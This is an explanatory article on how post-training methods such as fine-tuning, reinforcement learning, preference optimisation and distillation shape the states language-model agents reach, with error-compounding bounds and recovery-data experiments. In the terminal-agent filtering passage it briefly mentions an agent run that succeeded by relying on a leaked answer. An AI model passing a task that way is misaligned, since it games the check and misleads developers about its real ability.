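# How post-training methods shape the states that language-model agents meet in deployment

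## Agents, states and four ways of post-training

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. In post-training, developers then adjust the model's weights so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or uses tools. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out each command the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn.

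A model that answers a single question acts once, on text that someone else wrote. An agent may act a hundred times, and every input after the first contains the results of its own earlier actions. Post-training therefore changes both what an agent does in a given situation and which situations it gets into.

### A coding agent and its states

Software engineering is a convenient example because tests can show whether the work succeeded. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical set-up. The agent receives a bug report from GitHub and a sandboxed copy of the repository. On each turn it writes a command to search the files, open one, replace a range of lines, run the tests or any other shell command, or submit its work, which ends the attempt. The scaffold returns the command's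 output, including any error messages. The finished attempt scores 1 if the patch passes the validation tests and 0 otherwise.

The state is everything the model conditions on when it acts: the task, its own earlier reasoning and commands, and the environment's replies. The policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete run of states and actions, from the bug report to the end of the attempt. Some authors count each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and others count each whole turn. The choice usually makes little difference, because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

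The condition of the codebase also affects what the agent meets, though less directly. Golubev and colleagues class the file system, the source code and the running processes as a hidden state of the environment, because the agent sees only what its commands print. A bad edit at turn 5 may go unnoticed until it causes a test to fail at turn 20.

Suppose the bug concerns how a program reads dates, and the repository has two files with similar names. The agent searches at turn 1, lists a folder at turn 2, and opens the wrong file at turn 3. From turn 4 on, every input includes several hundred lines of irrelevant code, the agent's own comment on them, and perhaps a plan to change them. If the agent makes the change, tests that used to pass may start to fail, and their output also enters the history. A demonstration by an expert who opened the right file at turn 3 contains none of this.

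*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) records a small case of the same kind. The task was to save a list of file names, without the leading "./", to an output file. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, looked around at turn 1 and created a folder at turn 2. At turn 3 it restated the requirement correctly in its plan but ran a command that kept the "./". The mistake was now in both the output file and the text that the model would read next. A stronger model took over at turn 4, noticed the prefix in the output and overwrote the file. When the stronger model demonstrates the task itself, it goes straight to the correct command, so a student that learns only from that demonstration never sees this mistake or its repair.

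The state distribution describes how often a given policy, run in a given environment, reaches each state. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write it as an average over the steps of a run:

ρ(s) = (1/T) · Σ ρₜ(s), summed over steps t = 1 to T

Here T is the horizon, the number of steps in the task, and ρₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. Almost every long history is unique, so researchers can't write this distribution out for a language model and instead estimate it from sampled runs. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, stresses that the distribution changes whenever the policy does. For example, an update that makes the agent slightly more likely to run the tests early also puts more test output in the histories it later acts on.

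An agent can thus fail in two ways, which the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. The agent may rarely reach the useful states (it never opens the right file), or it may reach them but give the useful action too little probability (it opens the file and makes the wrong edit). Fixing one of these failures may not affect the other.

### Where the training states come from

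Zhao and colleagues sort training methods by where the trajectories come from. Training is on-policy if the current model produced them, and off-policy if something else did, such as a person, a stronger model, or an older version of the same model. The related terms online and offline instead describe whether new data keep arriving during training or the dataset is fixed.

The distinction between offline and online methods is not always sharp. Before their main training stage, Golubev and colleagues ran the starting model ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose patches passed the tests, and trained the model to reproduce them. The model had generated these trajectories itself, but with each update they became less like what it would now produce. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classifies this procedure, rejection fine-tuning, as offline.

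Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs token by token. For an agent, these outputs are usually the trajectories of an expert or a stronger model, called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is close to behaviour cloning, the older robotics term for learning directly from demonstrations. The feedback is dense because every token comes with a correct answer. The student trains on the states that the teacher reached. The range of states is often narrower still, because developers tend to discard the teacher's failed attempts, which contain many of the states in which something had gone wrong.

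Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats training as a classification problem on the pairs and needs no separate reward model, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains. The training states are those along the two outputs, whoever produced them. Zhao and colleagues classify the common version, which uses a fixed set of pairs, as off-policy. Online versions draw new pairs from the current model, so their training states are closer to the ones it visits. The feedback ranks one output above the other but doesn't identify which step made the difference.

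In reinforcement learning (RL), the current model makes its own attempts, and a reward raises or lowers the probability of the actions it took. The model therefore trains on states it reaches itself, including those where it has opened the wrong file. The feedback is usually sparse. Golubev and colleagues sample ten attempts at each problem, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the spread of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the attempt. If the tests pass in the end, a detour through the wrong file therefore gets the same credit as the good edit that followed it. When all ten attempts receive the same reward, the advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

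Distillation transfers behaviour from a teacher to a student, using trajectories produced by either one. If the student imitates the teacher's trajectories, the states are the same as in SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the trajectory and the teacher supplies a target or score for each token, typically based on the probability the teacher would have given that token. The student therefore gets dense feedback on states it reaches itself. This method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which closed commercial models generally do not provide.

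### One objective for all of them

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, show that several of these methods solve the same problem with different ingredients. Each training round chooses new weights θ for the model so as to

maximise E[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s) ], with s drawn from a context distribution and a from a label distribution.

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in state s, and E is the average over the samples. The procedure collects states, attaches an action to each, and makes that action more probable in proportion to the weight w. A negative weight makes it less probable. Li and colleagues add an optional penalty for changing the model too much in one round. They also treat the states, actions and weights as fixed data during the update, although the updated model will visit somewhat different states.

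| Method | Context distribution (states) | Label distribution (actions) | Weight w(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's trajectories | Teacher | 1 |
| RL (policy gradient) | Current model's trajectories | Current model | Advantage A(s, a) |
| On-policy distillation | Current model's trajectories | Current model | log π_teacher − log π_student, for action a in state s |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Outputs in the comparison pairs, fixed or fresh | Both outputs of each pair | Positive for the preferred output, negative for the rejected one |

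The first three rows come from Li and colleagues. The distillation weight comes from the reverse KL, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, averaged over what the student would do. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the weight is log 5, or about +1.6, and the token becomes more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the weight is about −3.9. This weight compares the teacher and student at only one state, whereas the advantage in RL depends on how the whole attempt ended, so it carries some information, however noisy, about the states an action led to.

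The last row follows from the gradient of DPO, but it fits the scheme less closely than the other rows. The weight is β · σ(r_rejected − r_preferred), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and r is β times the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference model. The weight is therefore largest when the model wrongly ranks the rejected output above the preferred one. It applies to the pair as a whole, whereas the other weights apply to one action or one attempt. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier included DPO, SFT and RL in a similar scheme based on data source, reward function and gradient coefficient.

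Jiang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, rewriting SFT as a special case of RL. If the model's sample matches the demonstration exactly, the implied reward is one divided by the probability of that sample. Otherwise, it is zero. Demonstrations to which the model assigns very low probability therefore carry a very large implied reward.

The table shows which pairs of methods differ in only one factor. SFT and on-policy distillation can use the same teacher but train on different states, while RL and on-policy distillation both train on the learner's states but use different feedback. Nie calls these two factors the state source and the signal source, and used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to test how much the state source matters. The table doesn't include the combination of the learner's states with the expert's actions, which is roughly the idea of DAgger, an algorithm from robotics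 and game playing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set it out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and Li and colleagues adapt it to coding agents.

According to Jiang and colleagues, developers usually apply SFT first and then RL, so the source of the training states changes partway through training.

### Two reasons why deployment looks different

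Covariate shift is a difference between the states seen in training and those met in use, while the right action in each state stays the same. For agents it has two causes, and people often conflate them.

The learner itself can cause the shift. Even when the tools, users and tasks stay the same as in training, the learner can leave the expert's path and reach states that the expert never did. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift and illustrate it with a self-driving car. In the demonstrations, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the learner comes to predict braking from its own previous action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Measuring error on held-out demonstrations does little to reveal this problem, because it tests the learner only in states the expert reached.

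*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) directly measures how the states an agent meets can differ from those in its training data, using a model distilled from a teacher to play a real-time game. The model chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in states from the teacher's play, but less often in states from its own play. Among situations with an enemy in view and ammunition left, 8.0% of those in the teacher's validation runs had no match in the training data, compared with 49.2% and 47.8% of those met in two rounds of data collection for retraining. Part of the difference arose because the agent repeated its last action whenever it had not decided in time, so the figures may not apply to an agent without a time limit.

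The environment can cause the shift too. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in what users ask, the available tools, what the tools return, and the whole domain of the task. For instance, a maintainer may rename a command, or a service that used to return a table may start returning an error. Even a perfect copy of the expert would meet these new states. Some of these changes go beyond covariate shift in the strict sense. A prompt that describes a tool's new behaviour puts the model in a new state, but if the behaviour changes without the prompt mentioning it, the same state may now call for a different action.

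On-policy training addresses the learner's own drift because it draws states from the current policy, so the learner trains on the states that its mistakes produce. However, the state distribution also depends on the environment, and on-policy training samples only the environment that the developers built. It helps with a changed environment to the extent that the old one happened to contain something similar. For example, an agent that often met failed commands in training may have learned to read error messages, and that habit could transfer, although the method does not ensure that it will.

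In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with RL in one of five environments at a time. Scores rose by roughly 15 to 79 points in the training environment and by about 3 points on average in the other four. Some scores fell. After training in a grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a web-shopping task dropped from 28.59 to 10.25.

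The two causes also interact. As Lv and colleagues point out, an unfamiliar reply at one turn stays in the history and affects every later decision, so a change in the environment can set off the learner's own drift. Even in an unchanged environment, the right states do not guarantee good feedback. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher assigns steadily lower probability to the student's text as a trajectory goes on. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) concludes that training has to balance how relevant a state is to the student against how reliable the teacher is in that state.

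### What researchers disagree about

Some researchers think imitation fails once an agent leaves the expert's path, while others think it is enough if the model and data are good. Those who want to train on the states the agent itself reaches disagree about whether the feedback there should be an expert's corrections, a teacher's token-by-token scores, or rewards for the outcome. Researchers in preference optimisation have a similar disagreement about whether to use fixed or fresh comparisons. Three disputed questions underlie these positions: whether errors compound in today's agents, whether the source of the states matters more than the kind of feedback, and whether the gains hold when the tools, users or environment change. Much of the controlled evidence on these questions comes from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

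## The view that imitation breaks down away from the expert's path

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on states that the expert reached, so the model's first mistake in deployment may lead to a state it wasn't trained on. A second mistake then becomes more likely and takes the model further from the expert's path.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. A policy violates this assumption because its actions affect its later inputs. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) repeats the diagnosis and gives the usual remedy, training on states from the learner's own runs.

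### The quadratic bound

Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path. Suppose also that it never finds its way back after its first mistake, and loses that step and every later one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the damage as follows. To make its first mistake at step t, the student must get t − 1 steps right and then err, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss over the whole task is

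L(T) = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to T

While εT is small, the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1) stays close to 1, and the sum is roughly ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. Doubling the length of the task then roughly quadruples the loss, because the student has twice as many chances to go wrong and loses twice as many steps on average when it does. In longer tasks the growth slows, since the student can't lose more than T steps.

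Ross and Bagnell's bound does not have the factor of one half. Under their theorem, if a task has T steps and each costs between 0 and 1, the student's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where ε is the student's average error rate over the expert's states. The errors may fall anywhere in the task, and in the worst case they all fall on the first step. The student then errs there with probability Tε and incurs an extra cost of 1 on each of the T steps, so its expected extra cost is T²ε.

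The bound is tight, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006). In that example, a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps for a model with a 1% error rate in training.

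The table gives the expected number of lost steps for a student with ε = 0.01, under three assumptions about what follows a mistake.

| Steps in the task | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery at each later step | Each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The error rate on the expert's path is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from recovery. A student that never recovers loses more than a third of a 100-step task. A student with a one-in-five chance of getting back to the path at each step spends about 5% of its time off the path in the long run, and its loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

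*A Reduction of Imitation Learning* gives a general bound of uTε on the student's extra loss, where u is the most loss that any single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the student's error rate on the states it visits itself. For a coding agent that opens the wrong file, u may be a turn or two, but for one that deletes the only copy of a file, u may be the whole rest of the task, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

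The bound is linear only if the task is recoverable and the student has a low error rate on the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. Expert demonstrations don't measure this error rate and do little to lower it, which is the main argument for training on the student's own states.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method beats quadratic growth, even if the student may ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. Plain behaviour cloning does as well as any method can on such problems. In their construction, a student that reaches an unfamiliar state has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it keeps losing reward. Asking the expert can therefore help only when the task has a more favourable structure, such as recoverability. Ross and Bagnell's theorem is also stated in terms of error counts, and sharper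 guarantees exist for the log loss that language models minimise.

### Exposure bias in generated text

Text-generation researchers had the same worry long before language-model agents became common. In the standard training method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead. Ranzato and colleagues (2016) called this mismatch exposure bias.

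Bengio and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a remedy, scheduled sampling, which replaces a growing share of the correct preceding tokens with the model's own predictions as training goes on. But the model is still trained to predict the next token of the original text, which may not fit after the model's own predictions. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert chooses an action for each state the learner reaches.

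Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this worry to argue against language models that generate one token at a time. If each token has probability p of keeping the answer acceptable, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With p = 0.99, it halves about every 70 tokens. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

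The formula describes the same process as the no-recovery column of the table. With p = 1 − ε, pⁿ is the chance that the student is still on the path after n steps. Adding up the chance that it has left the path by each of 100 steps gives the 37.2 lost steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. He proposes to test the formula against a model with two states, on and off the path, and some chance of returning at each step. A system that checks its work and tries again could fit that model much better than the formula. Agents can often make such checks, because they can detect errors from failed tests and error messages.

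In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the accumulation of error directly. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection served as the expert. The error at each token was the log of the expert's probability divided by the model's, averaged over the tokens the expert might choose. Arora and colleagues compared the model's total error on its own text with the total it would have had if its error per token had stayed at the level measured on human text.

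When the model always chose the most probable token, error accumulated to 61% above the no-accumulation baseline. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, it reached 70% above. Random sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, reduced the excess to 25%. Always choosing the most probable token also produced extremely repetitive text. One continuation repeatedly stated that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

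Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic, and the excess did rise roughly in line with length, but it was modest. The bound allows a total of up to several hundred times the baseline at this length, while the measured totals were at most 1.7 times the baseline. The expert was also a small language model, whose probabilities on strange text may be a poor guide to what a good writer would do next. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that He and colleagues (2019) had reached a different view, reporting that language models can recover from their own errors.

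### Why a good score on expert text can mislead

Developers commonly judge a language model by its perplexity, which is computed from the average loss per token on held-out human text. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the log of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on human text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The excess error ranged from 25% to 70% across decoding methods, even though they all used the same model with the same perplexity.

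Held-out text, like held-out demonstrations, never tests how a model performs after its own mistakes. The students in the first two columns of the table both err on 1% of the expert's states, so they would get the same held-out score, but over 100 steps one loses 37.2 steps and the other 4.6. Razied, a commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, makes the same point about GPT-4, arguing that it predicts well when the preceding text resembles human writing, but that each token it samples moves the text slightly further from what people write.

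A student can also have a low average loss on agent trajectories and still choose the wrong file. Most tokens in a command or file are easy to predict from their neighbours, but the outcome may depend on a single file name.

### What fine-tuning on agent trajectories teaches

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how well an agent performs with failed commands and error messages in its history. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 40.1% of simulated household tasks when its history contained no such text, and 6.7% when at least 40% of its history was such text. Hard tasks produce more errors, which accounts for some of the difference, but deleting the failed turns also improved results.

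Fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories works quickly for some things. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write testbenches, programs that exercise a hardware design in simulation. The model writes a draft, reads the simulator's report and revises the draft up to three times. A testbench passes if it exercises enough of the design. In the first stage of training, the student imitated a 30-billion-parameter teacher's drafts and revisions. Later stages used the student's own drafts, mostly its worst, with repairs from the teacher at first and then from the student.

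| Model | First draft passes | Passes after three revisions | Share of failed first drafts put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.7% | 28.4% | 17% |
| After the teacher's trajectories | 45.5% | 60.2% | 27% |
| After its own failed drafts as well | 48.2% | 69.2% | 41% |
| Teacher | 29.6% | 63.9% | 49% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Training on the teacher's trajectories more than tripled the student's first-draft pass rate, raising it well above the teacher's, partly because a filter kept only the teacher's more successful work. It improved repair less, and the student stayed far behind the teacher there. Training the student on its own failed drafts then hardly changed its first-draft pass rate but raised the share of failures it repaired from 27% to 41%.

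The later stages also involved more training, which could account for part of that gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared teacher repairs of the student's drafts with teacher repairs of the teacher's own drafts, using equal numbers of examples and simulator runs. Repairs of the student's drafts gave better results. In a separate test, starting from the student's worst drafts worked better than starting from its best drafts, its average ones or a random selection.

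### What the success filter removes

In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined how discarding failed trajectories affects the training data in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product matching a description. The expert, GPT-4, succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks, so discarding its failures left the other 65% without demonstrations. Lan and colleagues then had the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, attempt the tasks and added its successes to the data. After several rounds, about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed were still unsolved. The training data over-represented easy tasks from the start, and later rounds only partly corrected this.

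On many of the unsolved tasks, the student failed to use the next-page and back-to-search buttons. It bought one of the listed products even when all were too expensive. The expert often used these buttons in its failed runs, but the filter had thrown those runs away.

Discarding one run removed an example of how to correct a mistake. The task was to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. The expert, GPT-3, clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed the error and went back to the search, though the run eventually failed. The trained student could complete the same task from the beginning, but it did not recover when Lan and colleagues started it on the table lamp's page.

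Their method finds such places automatically by restarting the student at several points along an expert's run. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert's actions in between probably did harm, and the student needs to learn to recover from the later point. The method adds any successful continuation from there to the training data. The student's success rate on WebShop was 62%, compared with 53.6% with ordinary success filtering and 35.6% for GPT-4. The gain combines the effects of adding recoveries and including hard tasks that the filter had excluded. The method requires an environment that developers can reset to any intermediate state.

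Some projects have since made their filtering less strict. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the interactions that teach diagnosis. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes filtering runs by their process instead of their outcome. This filter can keep a failed run that contains useful diagnosis and repair, or remove a successful run that relied on a leaked answer. Neither work isolates how much the extra recoveries contribute.

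### Evidence from training on recoveries

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to supply the missing examples of recovery from failure. Xie and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks and saved the state of the machine at the end of each failed attempt. A stronger model then took over from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which hidden tests it had failed, so it had to find the fault itself. The researchers kept about 10,000 successful repairs, used 6,000 for fine-tuning and turned the rest into tasks for reinforcement learning.

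The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of demanding command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. This is a large gain for a model of that size, but it came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it can't be credited to the recovery demonstrations alone. Xie and colleagues chose real failures because errors that developers invent and insert into clean trajectories may differ from those a student model makes.

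In robotics, *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations generated by computer programs, which were very smooth and nearly identical. The policy never succeeded. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that small errors took the policy to states for which it had almost no examples of recovery. Success reached 81% once the processing of the demonstrations included added noise, which pushes the robot off the ideal path and so broadens the states in the data. Two further clean-up steps raised it to 95%. The effect may be weaker in an agent that types commands, because a robot arm moves continuously and drifts a little at every step.

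Other results suggest that more errors in the data are not always better. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared the longest and shortest successful runs by the same teacher on the same 1,100 hard tasks. The longest runs contained more errors and recoveries, but students trained on them did worse. A second test removed every run whose output contained an error message, which cut the data from 8,100 runs to 1,700. Students of three teachers lost more than 5%. A student of the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, lost only 1.5% despite the smaller dataset, so recoveries can't have been essential to what it learned. For the other three, the smaller dataset may explain the loss just as well as the missing errors do.

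These were the teacher's errors, however, and a strong teacher's errors may not resemble the student's. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains the student to reproduce the mistakes in a long run along with the repairs. *LEAF* (2026) found a related problem when it added whole failed runs to the training data of robot policies, with a label marking each run as a success or a failure. With the amount of training held fixed, one policy solved 2 of 31 new tasks within three attempts, down from 7, and another solved 1, down from 6. These numbers are small, but success fell on the training tasks too, partly because every failed run replaced a successful demonstration.

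How a mistake is used in training may therefore matter more than whether it appears in the data. Xie and colleagues put the student's failed history in the input and trained only on the tokens of the stronger model's repair. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, likewise keeps flawed earlier turns as context when the step to be learned corrects or bypasses them. This exposes the student to the state that follows a mistake without training it to make the mistake.

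## The view that imitation is enough when model and data are good

Ross and Bagnell took the student's error rate as given and worked out how much it could hurt performance. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also analyze how large the errors will be after training on n demonstrations. They prove that a student can avoid quadratic growth without training on its own states if it can represent its expert and trains with the log loss that language models already use. When an agent fails, developers who hold this view first improve the student and the demonstrations.

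### How log loss controls whole trajectories

The log loss on one action is −log π(a | s). It is zero if the student was certain of the expert's action and grows without limit as the probability the student gave that action approaches zero. Summed over a trajectory, it equals minus the log of the product of these probabilities. The probability of the whole trajectory also depends on the environment's replies, but that part is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest loss. Minimising the summed log loss therefore selects the student that gives the expert's complete runs the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation, so by standard results the student's distribution over trajectories approaches the expert's as n grows.

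Foster and colleagues measure the remaining gap by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. Let Π be the set of policies that the student could learn. If Π includes the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, each a whole trajectory. The bound grows with log|Π| because picking one policy out of a larger set takes more data. The horizon T does not appear in the bound.

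The next step is to use this distance to bound the lost reward, assuming the expert is deterministic. A run can lose reward only if the student disagrees with the expert at least once, and it can lose at most R, the largest total reward for the task. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement. This probability is the same whether the expert or the student is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. We can therefore bound it from demonstrations, even though they contain none of the states that follow a student's mistake.

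The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance for a student that errs on 1% of steps, because such a student disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63% of 100-step runs. To disagree in only 1% of runs, it would have to err on about one step in 10,000. Foster and colleagues argue that enough demonstrations will reduce its error rate to that level. Earlier analyses bounded the average error per step by about log|Π|/n and then multiplied by RT. Each part of that argument is tight for some problem, but under the theorem's conditions the two worst cases can't occur together. The demonstrations quickly reveal errors that are spread across many runs, and errors concentrated in a few runs don't reduce the reward in the others.

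### Bounds with and without an expert to ask

Leaving out constants, a student loses at most the following amounts of reward relative to a deterministic expert:

- R · log|Π| / n for behaviour cloning, when the total reward is at most R
- T · log|Π| / n for behaviour cloning, when each step can earn up to 1 and all steps share parameters
- T² · log|Π₁| / n for behaviour cloning, when each step can earn up to 1 and has its own parameters (Π₁ is the largest set of policies for a single step)
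- uT · log|Π| / n for DAgger, where u is again the cost of the worst single mistake

A coding agent that earns 1 for a working patch and 0 otherwise has R = 1, so its bound doesn't depend on task length as long as log|Π| doesn't either. A transformer applies the same weights at every step, so log|Π| doesn't grow just because the task has more steps.

The lack of parameter sharing also explains why Rajaraman and colleagues found quadratic growth to be unavoidable. Their learner keeps a separate table entry for each state at each step, so it has T times as much to learn. Even so, they point out that cloning loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example after a single expert trajectory. The example shows how much a learner can lose at a given error rate, but a sensible learner would not have that error rate. They also show that a learner given an exact model of how the environment responds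 can reduce the growth to T^1.5. It copies the expert in the demonstrated states, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its distribution of states close to the expert's.

DAgger's bound includes the factor u, so with shared parameters and a reward at every step, it beats the bound for cloning only if u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues prove that for any n and T, there is a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every learner loses at least a constant times T/n, even if it can question the expert. Online access to the expert therefore cannot improve on cloning in the worst case without further assumptions about the set of policies, though a particular agent may still benefit.

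Most language-model teachers are stochastic. They sample their outputs, so they may act differently in the same state. The bounds then shrink with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When R = 1, the bound still does not depend on the horizon. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow with T², but it grows only linearly in T if no single action changes the outcome by much. Querying the expert does not improve these worst cases either.

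Foster and colleagues nevertheless expect online access to help in practice, for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one of their examples, the expert chooses its first action by a complicated rule, but an agent can correct any wrong first action at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger only has to learn the correction, which takes a handful of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but coding agents may face something like it. An agent may need an expert's knowledge of the project to know which of 200 files contains a bug, but it may not need that knowledge to recognise that the file it has opened is irrelevant.

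### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural-network experts over horizons of 50 to 500 steps. One expert controlled a simulated walking figure and another played the Atari game BeamRider. The students had the same architecture as their experts but started from random weights. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that a longer run could not earn more. As the horizon grew, the loss barely changed for the walker and fell slightly for BeamRider, possibly because longer runs contain more training examples.

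The language experiment was less favourable. A six-layer transformer learned to close three kinds of bracket in the right order, and an identical network learned from its outputs. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the student's loss rose with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the more complex expert needed to close more brackets. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, also rose with the horizon. In a simple driving game, both complexity and loss rose much less. These results fit the theorem, but they limit what can be concluded from it about agents, because longer real tasks are usually harder as well.

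In the walking experiment, the student's log loss on unseen demonstrations also tracked its reward closely during training, whereas Arora and colleagues had found that perplexity was a poor indicator of a model's errors on its own text. But this student could represent its expert exactly, which a small agent learning from a large one rarely can.

The bounds describe how the loss scales, but a developer can't use them to work out how many demonstrations to collect. If every setting of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 90 billion, and the bounds guarantee nothing for a dataset of some thousands of trajectories. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already has most of the abilities it needs, so the amount left to learn must be far smaller, but the theorem gives no way to measure it.

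### When the student can't represent its teacher

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study students that cannot match their teacher with any choice of weights. Let ε² be the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher's trajectories and those of the best available student. Given unlimited data, a training method finds a student whose squared distance from the teacher is at most C · ε², where C is the approximation factor. A method with C = 1 finds the best student, but if C grows with the horizon, the method can produce a much worse student on long tasks even though a good one exists.

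For log loss, C is roughly T · log W, where W is the largest ratio between the teacher's probability for an action and a candidate student's. If the teacher gives a command a probability of 0.5 and a candidate gives it 0.005, W is at least 100. Log loss penalises such gaps heavily, so training may favour a candidate that is slightly wrong everywhere over one that is right in nearly every run. If the best student is at a distance of 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, training may produce a student at a distance of 0.1, ignoring constants and log W.

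Changing the loss can't remove the dependence on T. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C grows at least in proportion to T for any method that adds up separate losses for each step, and even for some methods that interact with the expert. But the proof relies on an extreme example in which each step has its own parameters and the best student's distance is 2^−T. In a 100-step task, that distance is so small that multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The result rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that the problem affects trained agents. A more worrying example exists for log loss, where the distance grows in proportion to T from a starting value that need not be tiny.

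The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator keeps C constant by comparing candidate students in pairs, using the probability each assigns to the whole trajectories. The score is bounded, so no single trajectory can determine the result. But the method has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

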